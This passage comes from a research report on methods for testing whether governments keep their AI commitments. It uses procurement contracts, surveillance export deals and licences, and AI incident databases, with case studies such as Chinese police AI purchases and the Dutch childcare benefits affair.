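Here i is the prefecture and t is the quarter. The term αₜ absorbs anything that changed across the whole country in a given quarter, such as a national surveillance campaign. The term γᵢ absorbs lasting differences between places, so Beijing's consistently high spending and frequent protests do not drive the result. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. The coefficient β measures whether a prefecture's police buy more than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

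The main estimate of β is about 0.20, meaning that an increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary) goes with an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in police AI contracts in the next quarter. By the paper's summary figures, that is roughly one extra contract for every 27 extra events. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back, as one would expect if officials were responding to it.

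Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. They reasoned that a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest on a particular day but shouldn't otherwise affect police orders for software. This method raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The estimate depends partly on the random division of the data, and the median across 100 divisions was 0.24. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size is less certain.

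The economists also tested whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition contracts. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new hires did desk work.

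The changes in hiring and protests are unusually good evidence that police used the AI they bought, because unused software would not have caused them. The evidence is indirect, though. Prefectures did not acquire AI at random, and a local government that buys more surveillance may also keep more protests out of the news. The economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which probably attract different amounts of censorship, so censorship is less likely to explain the results.

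The contracts also all predate UNESCO's recommendation, and nearly all predate the G20's AI principles of June 2019, so they can't show that China broke either commitment. To show a breach, a researcher would need to find police buying or running similar systems after November 2021, and then decide when a face database becomes mass surveillance. A system for 30 million people would qualify under any reasonable definition.

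### Open contract data in Europe and the United States

Western governments publish far more about their purchases. The EU's Tenders Electronic Daily site carries notices from every member state for contracts above a threshold, roughly €140,000 when a central government body buys goods or services. Britain lists smaller contracts too, on Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. In the United States, USAspending.gov covers most federal contracts, including many small orders, and anyone can download the data.

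AI purchases are hard to find even when more data is available. The EU's standard product codes date from 2008 and include none for AI, and an American entry may describe a purchase in three or four words. A benefits agency's fraud model might appear under "software support services". Researchers therefore need keyword lists, supplier lists and hand checks, as those who study China do, although they can more easily ask the buyer for the full contract.

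Searches of procurement records have revealed systems that agencies had not announced. In August 2020 Tech Inquiry, a small American nonprofit that searches contract data, noticed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought $224,000 worth of licences from Clearview AI. Clearview's software compares a face with billions of photographs that the company copied from the web. Leaked files had already suggested that ICE staff had tried the software, but the contract data provided an official record of a purchase. This was four months before an executive order required agencies to list their AI.

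That record listed the buyer, the seller and the price. It did not include how many officers had access, how many searches they ran or what rules they had to follow. Information about the purpose came from Clearview's chief executive, who told reporters that criminal investigators, including a child exploitation unit, would use the software.

### From purchase to use

An agency can buy a system and never use it. The table shows how much a researcher could learn about the welfare-fraud model from contract records.

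| Question | Evidence in contract records | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency intend to use such a model? | Strong, from the tender | Little |
| Who supplied it, and at what price? | Usually strong, from the award notice | Invoices, for the final cost |
| Does the agency use it? | Weak, from renewals and maintenance payments | Staff accounts, system logs, letters to claimants |
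| How many people does it affect? | Occasional, from a required capacity | Numbers of claims scored |
| What safeguards does it have? | Occasional, from the tender's requirements | Test results, risk assessments, appeal records |

Renewals deserve more attention as evidence of use. An agency that pays for a third year of licences is probably using them, and one that lets a pilot contract lapse probably isn't using the system. Tenders can also show which safeguards an agency required. If it required its supplier to record the reasons for every score, it at least had the means to explain a decision to a claimant. A tender without this requirement doesn't prove that the feature was missing, since the agency might have built it itself.

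A researcher who counted every purchase as a deployment would include systems that nobody had used. Those systems cannot breach a principle, so scoring them as passes would make the gap look smaller than it is. It is safer to treat contracts as leads and count a system only after finding some sign of use.

### Purchases that leave no clear record

Secrecy hides the most sensitive purchases. In the 2020 Chinese data, 14,024 notices were confidential and 2,270 were secret, together a quarter of the total. Outsiders could count these notices and read their titles, but could not see the kind of details given in public notices. CSET's two later datasets contain no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Public records therefore show the PLA's small commercial purchases, and information about the rest has to come from leaked documents and other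 sources.

Western procurement records have the same gap. EU governments can exempt contracts from the normal rules when they involve essential security interests, and classified American contracts do not appear on USAspending.gov.

AI can also be hard to find in procurement records when it is part of a larger purchase. A benefits agency might get its fraud model as one module of a ten-year IT contract, or through an update to software it already uses, and neither would produce a notice that mentions AI. In April 2025 ICE ordered ImmigrationOS, a platform for tracking people through the immigration system, by adding about $30 million to an existing contract with Palantir. A search limited to new contracts would have missed it. There may be no contract for systems that an agency's own staff build, and there is none for free trials, which Clearview offered to many police officers.

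### China's tightening of access

Chinese procurement records have become harder to access from abroad. In spring 2023, according to investingLive, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had restricted or cut off foreign access to databases of procurement documents, company registrations, patents and academic journals. A later Journal article, summarised by Fox News, attributed this partly to American think tanks' research on cooperation between China's army and its technology companies, which is the subject of the CSET studies.

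Procurement records are less useful without company records. Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) reported that Wind, a large Chinese data provider, had stopped letting clients outside the mainland use its registry data. Without such data, a researcher may have the name of a winning bidder but not know who owns it or whether it makes facial recognition systems. Both the CSET study of suppliers and the economists' list of firms relied on registration data.

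Researchers have ways around the restrictions. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) mentions private networks that give a researcher a Chinese internet address, and people who sell restricted documents on the shopping site Taobao. CSET's researchers evidently found a way, since their notices run to the end of 2024. But their data has a gap between January and April 2023, and any later fall in the number of notices could mean either that the PLA was buying less AI or only that it was publishing fewer notices.

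The research has also become harder to check. CSET put the raw contract data for its 2021 study online, so anyone could recode the 343 contracts and dispute the result. By the time of the 2026 study, the requests for proposals were no longer accessible online. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. Readers who doubt a finding, such as the PLA's request for deepfake equipment for Tibet, have to contact the researchers, who have invited questions.

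## What can export and trade data show?

Governments often buy surveillance AI from foreign companies, so part of the gap between principle and practice comes from what countries sell. A state that has endorsed human rights principles may use facial recognition carefully at home while its companies supply a foreign police force that uses it against protesters. Almost every country publishes customs statistics, but they don't identify which sales involve AI.

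Customs officers classify goods mainly by physical type. The Standard International Trade Classification, which the UN uses to make national trade figures comparable, has no code for AI. Cameras with and without facial recognition can share a code, and software that a police force downloads does not pass through customs. Researchers therefore compile their own lists of deals from company announcements and news reports.

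### A list of 1,636 deals

The largest such list is in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a working paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied Chinese police purchases. The latest version dates from April 2025. They began with 1,300 sources behind an earlier index from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They used software to extract the exporter, importer, company and year from each text, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

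The team then searched the website and news coverage of every company in those sources, and did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in a financial database. The final list has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

Because a person verified every deal, the list should contain few false ones. The team also reread 206 documents about Google that the software had rejected, and found two real deals it had missed. This is a good result, but the check can't reveal deals that nobody announced. The list also includes sales from one company to another, so a deal on it is not necessarily a government deployment. However, the main results are similar for "smart city" systems alone, which governments usually buy.

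China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States was second with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. A country that exports a lot of everything will also export a lot of AI, so the economists compared AI with other advanced goods:

link = β₀ + β₁ China + β₂ AI + β₃ (China × AI) + controls + error

The link is 1 if one country sold a given technology to another, and 0 if it did not. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more China favours AI over other advanced goods than other exporters do. The estimate is 0.47, or 47 percentage points, and no other country's estimate is within ten points of it.

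That number is less reliable than the simple counts. The comparison goods are 16 customs categories, including steam turbines and radioactive materials, that the economists matched to technologies such as drones and genomics. Customs offices record those goods routinely, while the AI deals come from publicity. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. It implies that Chinese sales links are about 12 points more common in AI than in the other goods, but in the estimates for China's exports alone they are 38 to 60 points less common.

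### Autocracies, weak democracies and unrest

The economists call a country a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and group all others as autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for the rest, partly because they are richer. But relative to their imports of other advanced goods, autocracies and weak democracies were about three percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from any given country.

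The difference is much larger for Chinese sales. China was 22 points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for the same difference in its other exports. Chinese aid to the buyers did not explain this. American exports had no clear tilt either way, but this doesn't mean American companies avoided autocracies and weak democracies. The paper reproduces one company's announcement of a deal with Kuwait.

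American companies may be more reluctant to publicise these sales. Three of the 23 on the list, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced restrictions on such sales, the earliest in 2018. The results for China were similar when the economists left out the United States. They were also similar when the economists used only deals from before 2018, although the tilt was then smaller.

They next tested whether governments bought during unrest, using the same database of news events as in their study of Chinese police. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Imports did not rise in the years before or after. The economists found no such pattern for American AI, for other Chinese goods or among mature democracies.

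They read this as a sign that unrest leads governments to buy. That is plausible, but the estimates are at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data are also annual, so a deal signed in March would count as a response to protests that October. The measure of unrest is broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Beraja and colleagues are more cautious about what happens afterwards. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI in years of high unrest later scored worse on an index of how free and fair their elections were. The economists suggest that a government's decision to tighten its control may explain both the imports and the worse elections, and they do not conclude that the AI damaged the elections. Other results support that reading. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, and elections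 also deteriorated, though less clearly, where governments bought American AI during unrest.

One of 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. A difference of four countries is too small to be conclusive.

### Carnegie's index of AI surveillance

Steven Feldstein compiled the AI Global Surveillance Index for Carnegie with a simpler aim, to find out which governments had these tools at all. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) covered 176 countries and found that at least 75 used AI for surveillance. Sixty-four had facial recognition, 56 had smart city platforms, which connect cameras and sensors to a control centre, and 52 had "smart policing" tools such as crime prediction. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32.

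Feldstein worked with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, going through news articles, company documents and campaign groups' reports country by country. He accepted blog posts and other weak sources only if several agreed. A country entered the index if these sources documented a relevant system, whether a few cameras or a national network. He did not score how heavily each government used AI, because so little information existed that the scores would mostly reflect the researcher's judgement. He left out Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary and several other countries where the evidence was only anecdotal, so the count of 75 countries is a minimum.

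Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* extended the coverage to 179 countries. His *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) reported that 97 of them had known AI surveillance capabilities and that 52 of the 97 were democracies. The rise from 75 to 97 doesn't measure how fast the technology spread, because Feldstein had three more years of sources and his later count also covered tools that monitor social media. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still presents the 2019 version, so a citation of "the Carnegie index" is ambiguous without the year.

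The index and the list of deals can't confirm each other, because the economists started from Feldstein's sources. If he missed a system because no journalist had written about it, it is probably missing from their list too.

### What it means for a democracy to be in the index

In 2019, Feldstein's index included 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Feldstein did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, so these figures don't show that democracies were more likely to break their principles. He considers the quality of a country's government the most important influence on whether it abuses the tools. Democracies also tend to have more money for cameras and more journalists to report on them, which could make them more likely to appear in the index.

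A country appears in the index when public sources describe its government as having a certain kind of tool. The index doesn't show what rules govern the tool, whom it affects or how well it works. India and France were both in the index. In India, according to a source Feldstein quotes, police used facial recognition in sweeps that often targeted poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. In France, Huawei gave the town of Valenciennes an upgraded camera system and command centre as a showcase. Some entries may barely count as deployments. Feldstein mentions a Kenyan smart city project that had made very little progress after thirteen years.

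The presence of a tool would prove a breach only if the government had promised not to have it. UNESCO's rejection of mass surveillance comes closest to such a promise, but a smart city platform that manages traffic would not violate it. For most principles, an entry in the index only identifies a country whose deployments a researcher should test. Absence from the index is even weaker evidence, as Azerbaijan's later imports illustrate.

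### Licences for surveillance exports

Governments have much better records than any researcher on goods that need an export licence. Many base their rules on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 members added tools for hacking into devices and for monitoring internet traffic. The lists are not legally binding, and each government decides how to apply them.

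The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation is binding, although member states issue the licences. It covers listed items, such as phone interception equipment, and has a "catch-all" clause for unlisted items intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Facial recognition is not listed, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes it among the tools the catch-all might cover. The clause depends largely on exporters to report the risk, and Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out that doing so is against their interest. Licence statistics therefore mostly concern equipment that may contain no AI, and many of the products in Feldstein's index never appear in them.

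The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (June 2026) has the latest figures. In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, and 233 of the applications were for phone interception systems. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, so about 4% of decisions were refusals. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, or about 6%. A low refusal rate could mean that officials are lax, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal.

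The figures also depend on what member states choose to report. Sweden reported no applications for 2023, although trade data show that MSAB, a Swedish company that makes tools for extracting data from locked phones, exported to India that year. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that it omits some information for secrecy reasons, and that such tools may fall outside the definition because they are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance.

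The biggest problem for researchers is a reporting rule that the Commission set in January 2024. It has member states list the types of equipment and the destinations separately, so a reader can see that somebody applied to export intrusion software and that somebody applied to export to Rwanda, but usually not whether these were the same application. The Commission says that few companies export these items, so combining the lists could identify them. Human Rights Watch replies that the Regulation requires this information and that the combined lists would not include company names.

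Human Rights Watch tried to get around this by sending freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states. Seven supplied data, eight licensing authorities said they had reported no such exports, and the rest refused or did not answer. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, were among those that supplied no data.

In a few cases the researchers could work out which equipment a country had licensed for a particular destination. Poland's 2023 data included applications for only one type of equipment, interception systems, and no refusals. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Poland must have licensed interception systems for export there. Bulgaria supplied data on licences granted rather than applications, which showed that in 2022 it had allowed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. A licence only permits an export,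 so the researchers would need customs or company records to confirm delivery.

### Is the seller's government answerable?

The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". That leaves open whether a government that endorses human rights principles should be held responsible for what its companies sell.

There is a reasonable case for not counting a private company's exports against its government. The buyer decides how to use the equipment, most of which has lawful uses, and the company is not part of the state. The OECD's AI principles apply to developers as well as users of AI, but they have no clause on exports. Officials can also argue that if they refuse a sale, the buyer will go to a Chinese supplier instead. That may well be true, but it only means that refusing would have little effect. A government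 that had promised not to supply repressive police forces would still break its promise by supplying one that could have bought elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch argues that states' human rights obligations include regulating surveillance exports and checking that the rules work. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called for strong export controls and supported a moratorium on licences until buyers have proper safeguards. EU governments have accepted part of this argument in law. The Regulation requires them to consider the risk that an item will be used for repression, and their common rules on arms exports require them to refuse the export if that risk is clear. Human Rights Watch thinks the Regulation's requirement is too weak, because an official can consider the risk and still approve the sale.

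A government's responsibility for an export depends largely on whether the export needed a licence. The government decides whether to grant a licence, so it can fairly be held to account for that decision based on the information it had, but not for everything the buyer later did. If a company sells facial recognition software that needs no licence, there is no licensing decision to judge. Critics would have to show that endorsing the principles obliged the government to require a licence, and the OECD's general call to promote respect for human rights is weak support for that claim.

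Export data are a better test of commitments that mention exports. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools, and its code of practice for states includes commitments on export controls. SIPRI (2026) has published a guide to help governments carry out those commitments. A test based on the code would cover spyware exports but not most surveillance AI.

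### A test for seller states

The test could judge one licence at a time. The researcher chooses a commitment that covers the export and considers only licences granted after the exporting government accepted it. She then checks whether a court, a UN body or an established research group had documented, by the date of the licence, the buyer's government using similar tools against journalists, activists or opponents. If so, the seller passes only if it can show that it assessed this risk for this buyer and had good reason to think safeguards would work. It fails if it made no such assessment. If the necessary records are secret, the verdict is undetermined.

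The two exports that Human Rights Watch traced took place before the 2025 Pall Mall code, but the duty in the Dual-Use Regulation applied to both.

| Question | Poland to Rwanda, 2023 | Bulgaria to Azerbaijan, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the state license? | Interception systems | Intrusion software, interception systems or both |
| Which body was the buyer? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Had the destination's government misused similar tools? | Yes, spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017 | Yes, earlier surveillance of journalists and civil society |
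| Did the seller assess the risk? | The ministry says it did and found none | The ministry says it bars exports that conflict with human rights commitments, but will not discuss this one |
| Verdict | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Poland's answer is hard to believe given Rwanda's record, and a coder who read the written assessment might well give it a failing score. But a telecoms regulator, for example, would pose a different risk as a buyer than an intelligence service would, and Human Rights Watch has no evidence that anyone in Rwanda misused the Polish equipment.

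Even the EU's combined figures can put limits on the size of the problem. Suppose 40 of the 320 applications in 2024 were for countries with a documented record of misuse. Member states granted 293 licences that year, so if each application received at most one, no more than 27 applications failed. Between 13 and 40 of the applications for those countries must then have succeeded, which is between 4% and 14% of all licences granted. These limits are approximate, because some decisions will concern applications from the previous year, and they only show how many licences need the full test.

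That test lacks data on what equipment each destination received, which body received it, the reasons for the licence, and sales of facial recognition and other products that need no licence. Britain publishes its licensing decisions by country, most recently for 2025 in *Strategic export controls* (2026), but the buyer and the reasons are harder to find for any country. The test can't be run on a government that publishes no licence data. China, the largest exporter on the economists' list, doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

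The Commission is now evaluating whether the Dual-Use Regulation has met its objectives, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to make member states report the exporter, the buyer, the value and the reason for each decision. A smaller change would be to publish the equipment and destination together, without company names. Researchers could then match the two even when a country exports more than one kind of equipment.

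## What can incident databases show?

Contracts and export licences are evidence that a government acquired an AI system, but they rarely reveal what happened to the people it was used on. That evidence usually comes from those people, or from a lawyer, journalist or watchdog who took up their case. Since 2018, several groups have collected such cases in incident databases, which list reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Most entries rest on news reports, so the databases mostly cover harms that reached the press, which are probably a small and unusual sample of those that occurred.

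### Who decides what goes in

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts submissions from anyone through a web form. Editors then decide whether the submitted article or court filing describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. An allegation is enough, so an entry doesn't establish that the harm took place. The editors group all reports of one event under one number and record who developed the system, who deployed it and who was allegedly harmed.

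By spring 2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the incidents in the May 2024 data. The most active submitters are or were editors of the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

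The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them. Its scope is broader, covering ordinary algorithms as well as AI, so a fraud checklist with rules written by people, which falls outside the OECD's definition of AI, could still be included. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" there in September 2024. The repository supplied 1,478 of the 9,705 entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew from the three main databases.

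The third is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The models then assess the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common result. The OECD does not verify the reports.

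The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a trial or official inquiry months later may appear as a new event. This matters for government systems, which often come under scrutiny slowly. The OECD counted about 17,100 incidents and hazards in the monitor in August 2026, but that figure can't be treated as the number of separate events that happened.

### How many entries concern governments?

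None of the three databases has a reliable count of incidents involving government systems. The best clue comes from the AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, who sorts new entries by theme. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) put 7 of the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 in a group for policing, public services and institutional decisions. Atherton put 8 of the 148 entries from the next three months in a similar group. The two groups make up 15 of 257 entries, or about 6%.

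The grouping is imprecise. One of the 15 entries concerns the chat company Discord, which wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and at least seven entries about public bodies are in other groups. These include a US Navy drone vessel that capsized a support boat and a South African government white paper with fictitious references. Regrouping these entries would raise the share to roughly 8%. Most of the remaining entries involve scams, fake videos, chatbot conversations and self-driving cars.

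The OECD's monitor has an industry label, "Government, security, and defence", but the label doesn't identify who deployed the system. For example, the OECD's software gave it to a case in which prosecutors in Singapore charged a man with using AI to fake a picture of a crocodile in a reservoir. The authorities had searched for the crocodile, so the government was the victim. A researcher looking for government deployments has to read the entries one by one.

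### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to be recorded in an incident database. These filters can be grouped into four stages. Someone has to notice the harm (detection), recognise that an AI system contributed to it (attribution) and make it public (disclosure). A database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope (capture).

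People are more likely to notice sudden harms. A claimant whose payments stop will notice within days, but a family that a model keeps near the bottom of a housing list may never learn that anything went wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report.

Whether people attribute a harm to AI depends heavily on what the government tells them. A claimant who loses money may not know that a model selected her claim. If the agency starts to mention the model in its letters, more claimants will trace their losses to it, so the agency's recorded incidents may rise because it disclosed more.

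An incident becomes public only if somebody has the means and freedom to publish it. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz report that organisations' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 AIID incidents they studied. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed the other 456. The true share of internal discoveries is surely higher, but agencies seldom publicise mistakes they find and fix themselves, so those cases are missing from the database.

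Which incidents get recorded depends on language and on what a few editors happen to be researching. While adding the May to July entries, Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur in a country.

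An invented example shows how these losses compound. Suppose AI systems in each of two countries cause 1,000 harms a year. In the open country, a harm's chances of passing the four stages are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, where each figure applies to the harms that passed the previous stage. In the closed country, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Harms remaining | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
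| Occurred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone noticed | 800 | 500 |
| Someone traced it to AI | 640 | 250 |
| Someone made it public | 448 | 100 |
| A database recorded it | 269 | 30 |

The databases record about 27% of the harms in the open country and 3% in the closed one, so the open country appears nine times worse even though the two governments behaved identically. No single stage accounts for this gap, since a harm is at most twice as likely to get through any one stage in the open country. Even if the closed country caused three times as many harms, it would have 90 entries to the open country's 269.

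### Why counts don't give rates

In May 2024 the AIAAIC Repository listed 424 incidents for the United States alone and 53 for China, a ratio of eight to one, by Agarwal and Nene's count. Part of the gap may reflect the number of American AI companies, and part may reflect coverage by the English-language press. The figures cover all AI, not only the systems governments run. These causes can't be separated using the counts alone, and a ranking of countries by incidents would mostly reflect their press coverage and their visibility to foreign editors.

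Comparing a country with its own past can also mislead, because the biases in these databases often change, as they did when Atherton began searching the Balkan press. Mengesha and colleagues rightly argue that a bias cancels out when a researcher compares two periods if it stays the same.

California provides one good test of whether trends in incident databases can be trusted, because companies that run self-driving cars there must file reports with the state's motor vehicle department. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified phases in how the risk developed, such as a period of rising risk, first from the AIID alone and then from the official reports. Agreement between the two was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). Experts who read the same data did find turning points that the statistics had missed. Incident counts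 are unlikely to do better for welfare models, whose failures are less public than car crashes.

Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how often a system is used. Mengesha and colleagues used figures from OpenAI and other sources to estimate that chatbots in the United States responded badly to users seeking support about suicide or self-harm 2.4 million times in 2024 and 4 million times in 2025. The number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated risk per conversation fell from about 60% to 33%. The AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which would suggest a rising risk and a problem hundreds of thousands of times smaller. Likewise, a benefits agency that extends its fraud model from one region to ten may appear in the news more often while making fewer mistakes per claim.

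Compliance rates are hard to estimate from incident reports. Mumtaz and colleagues studied 480 incidents and, in 77% of them, found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a system goes into use. But they relied largely on keywords in press reports, and journalists seldom describe a company's monitoring procedures. The monitoring requirement also did not yet apply to anyone when the study came out in May 2026. The study rated 87.5% of incidents that the organisation itself had detected as compliant or partly compliant, against 5.3% of the others. However, it used the way an incident was detected as one of its criteria for compliance, so the difference is largely a result of the scoring method.

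### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

One incident that investigators have documented well can prove much more than a thousand database entries. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known case of a European government harming people in a process that involved a self-learning model.

From 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit. The model had learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not shown why an application had scored high, so they had little basis for deciding that the model was wrong. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality,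 and found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

A database entry that blames "an algorithm" for the whole affair is misleading, because the model caused only part of it. Separate fraud teams investigated entire childminding agencies, and the office demanded repayment of a full year's benefit over small errors, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, but it is unclear how many of them the model had selected.

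The parents knew at once that something was wrong, but attributing the harm to the model took years. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents who had used one childminding agency, and the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of them in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story from 2018, along with two members of parliament. Most of the early coverage was about officials who treated parents as fraudsters. The model received wide attention only when the regulator published its report, seven years after the office had begun using it. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

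The Netherlands endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019. According to the regulator, the office had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, so the best-documented failing ended seven months before the endorsement. It broke data protection law, but it didn't breach the principles because the government had not yet endorsed them. Most of the news about the model dates from 2020 and 2021, so a researcher who dated the case by its coverage would wrongly place the failing after the endorsement.

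There may still be a breach on other grounds. The office used the model until 2020, and in December 2019, seven months after the endorsement, parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. If the model had selected any of those parents, the office was withholding what they needed to challenge the result. To show this, a researcher would need individual cases with the dates of the score and the refusal.

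The Netherlands also ranks near the top of the scorecards. The institutions that help a country's score, such as an independent regulator, are also the reason the public knows about the model, so the high ranking doesn't mean that the affair was a fluke or that the scorecards are worthless.

One such case is enough to prove that a practice existed. It also gives researchers specific questions to ask elsewhere, such as whether a benefits model uses nationality and whether caseworkers can see the reasons for a score. But the evidence has to come from the regulator's findings or the court file, which the database entry only helps to locate. For example, an August 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor on mass surveillance in Argentina summarises a report by Amnesty. Anyone testing Argentina against UNESCO's rejection of mass surveillance would have to assess Amnesty's evidence, since the entry adds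 none.

### Matching incidents with earlier disclosures

Researchers can also use recorded incidents to check whether the organisation responsible had disclosed the risk beforehand, which does not require knowing how many harms went unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this for companies in November 2026.

The researchers combined the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Companies listed in the United States must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in the incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed with a person's at a kappa of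 0.92.

For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from before and after the event. The table shows the results and the equivalent for a government's register of AI systems.

| Outcome | Companies | Equivalent for a register |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 (44.5%) | The agency had already listed the system |
| Disclosed only after | 99 (5.2%) | The agency listed it once the harm was public |
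| Disclosed only before | 7 (0.4%) | The agency removed the entry |
| Never disclosed | 950 (50.0%) | The system never appeared |

Companies disclosed risks that could cost them money. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents did not reproduce this gap, so differences in how much companies disclose do not explain it. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

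The matching is lenient because a company gets credit for any warning about the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat 50% as an upper bound. They also stress that a company that never disclosed a risk may not have broken the law, because the risk may have been too small to matter to investors.

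A register would allow a stricter match, since it is supposed to list individual systems. A researcher would collect only incidents in which a public body deployed the system and the register's rules required an entry. She would then look for the system in the last release before the harm began and the first one after. If the system is listed, she could also check whether the agency had mentioned the risk of that harm. If an entry is too vague to show whether it describes the system, the result is undetermined. Some missing entries would be due to ordinary carelessness, given the errors that GAO found in American inventories.

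The result would be an estimate of the share of harmful systems that governments list, which is one of the two figures needed to correct the gap observed in a register. The estimate would probably be too high, because journalists can find listed systems more easily than unlisted ones, so the failures of listed systems are more likely to be recorded as incidents. If a quarter of the systems behind known incidents were on the register, the true share of harmful systems listed would probably be less than a quarter.

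The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Atherton describes five of the seven public-sector entries from February to April 2026 in some detail. Two concern the US Department of Homeland Security, which has to file in the federal inventory. The others involve an English police force, a licensing department in Washington state and an arrest in a North Dakota fraud case, none of which the federal inventory covers. A useful sample would need several years of incidents from all three databases, and probably from more than one country. Careful methods for combining the databases and estimating what all of them miss would also help.

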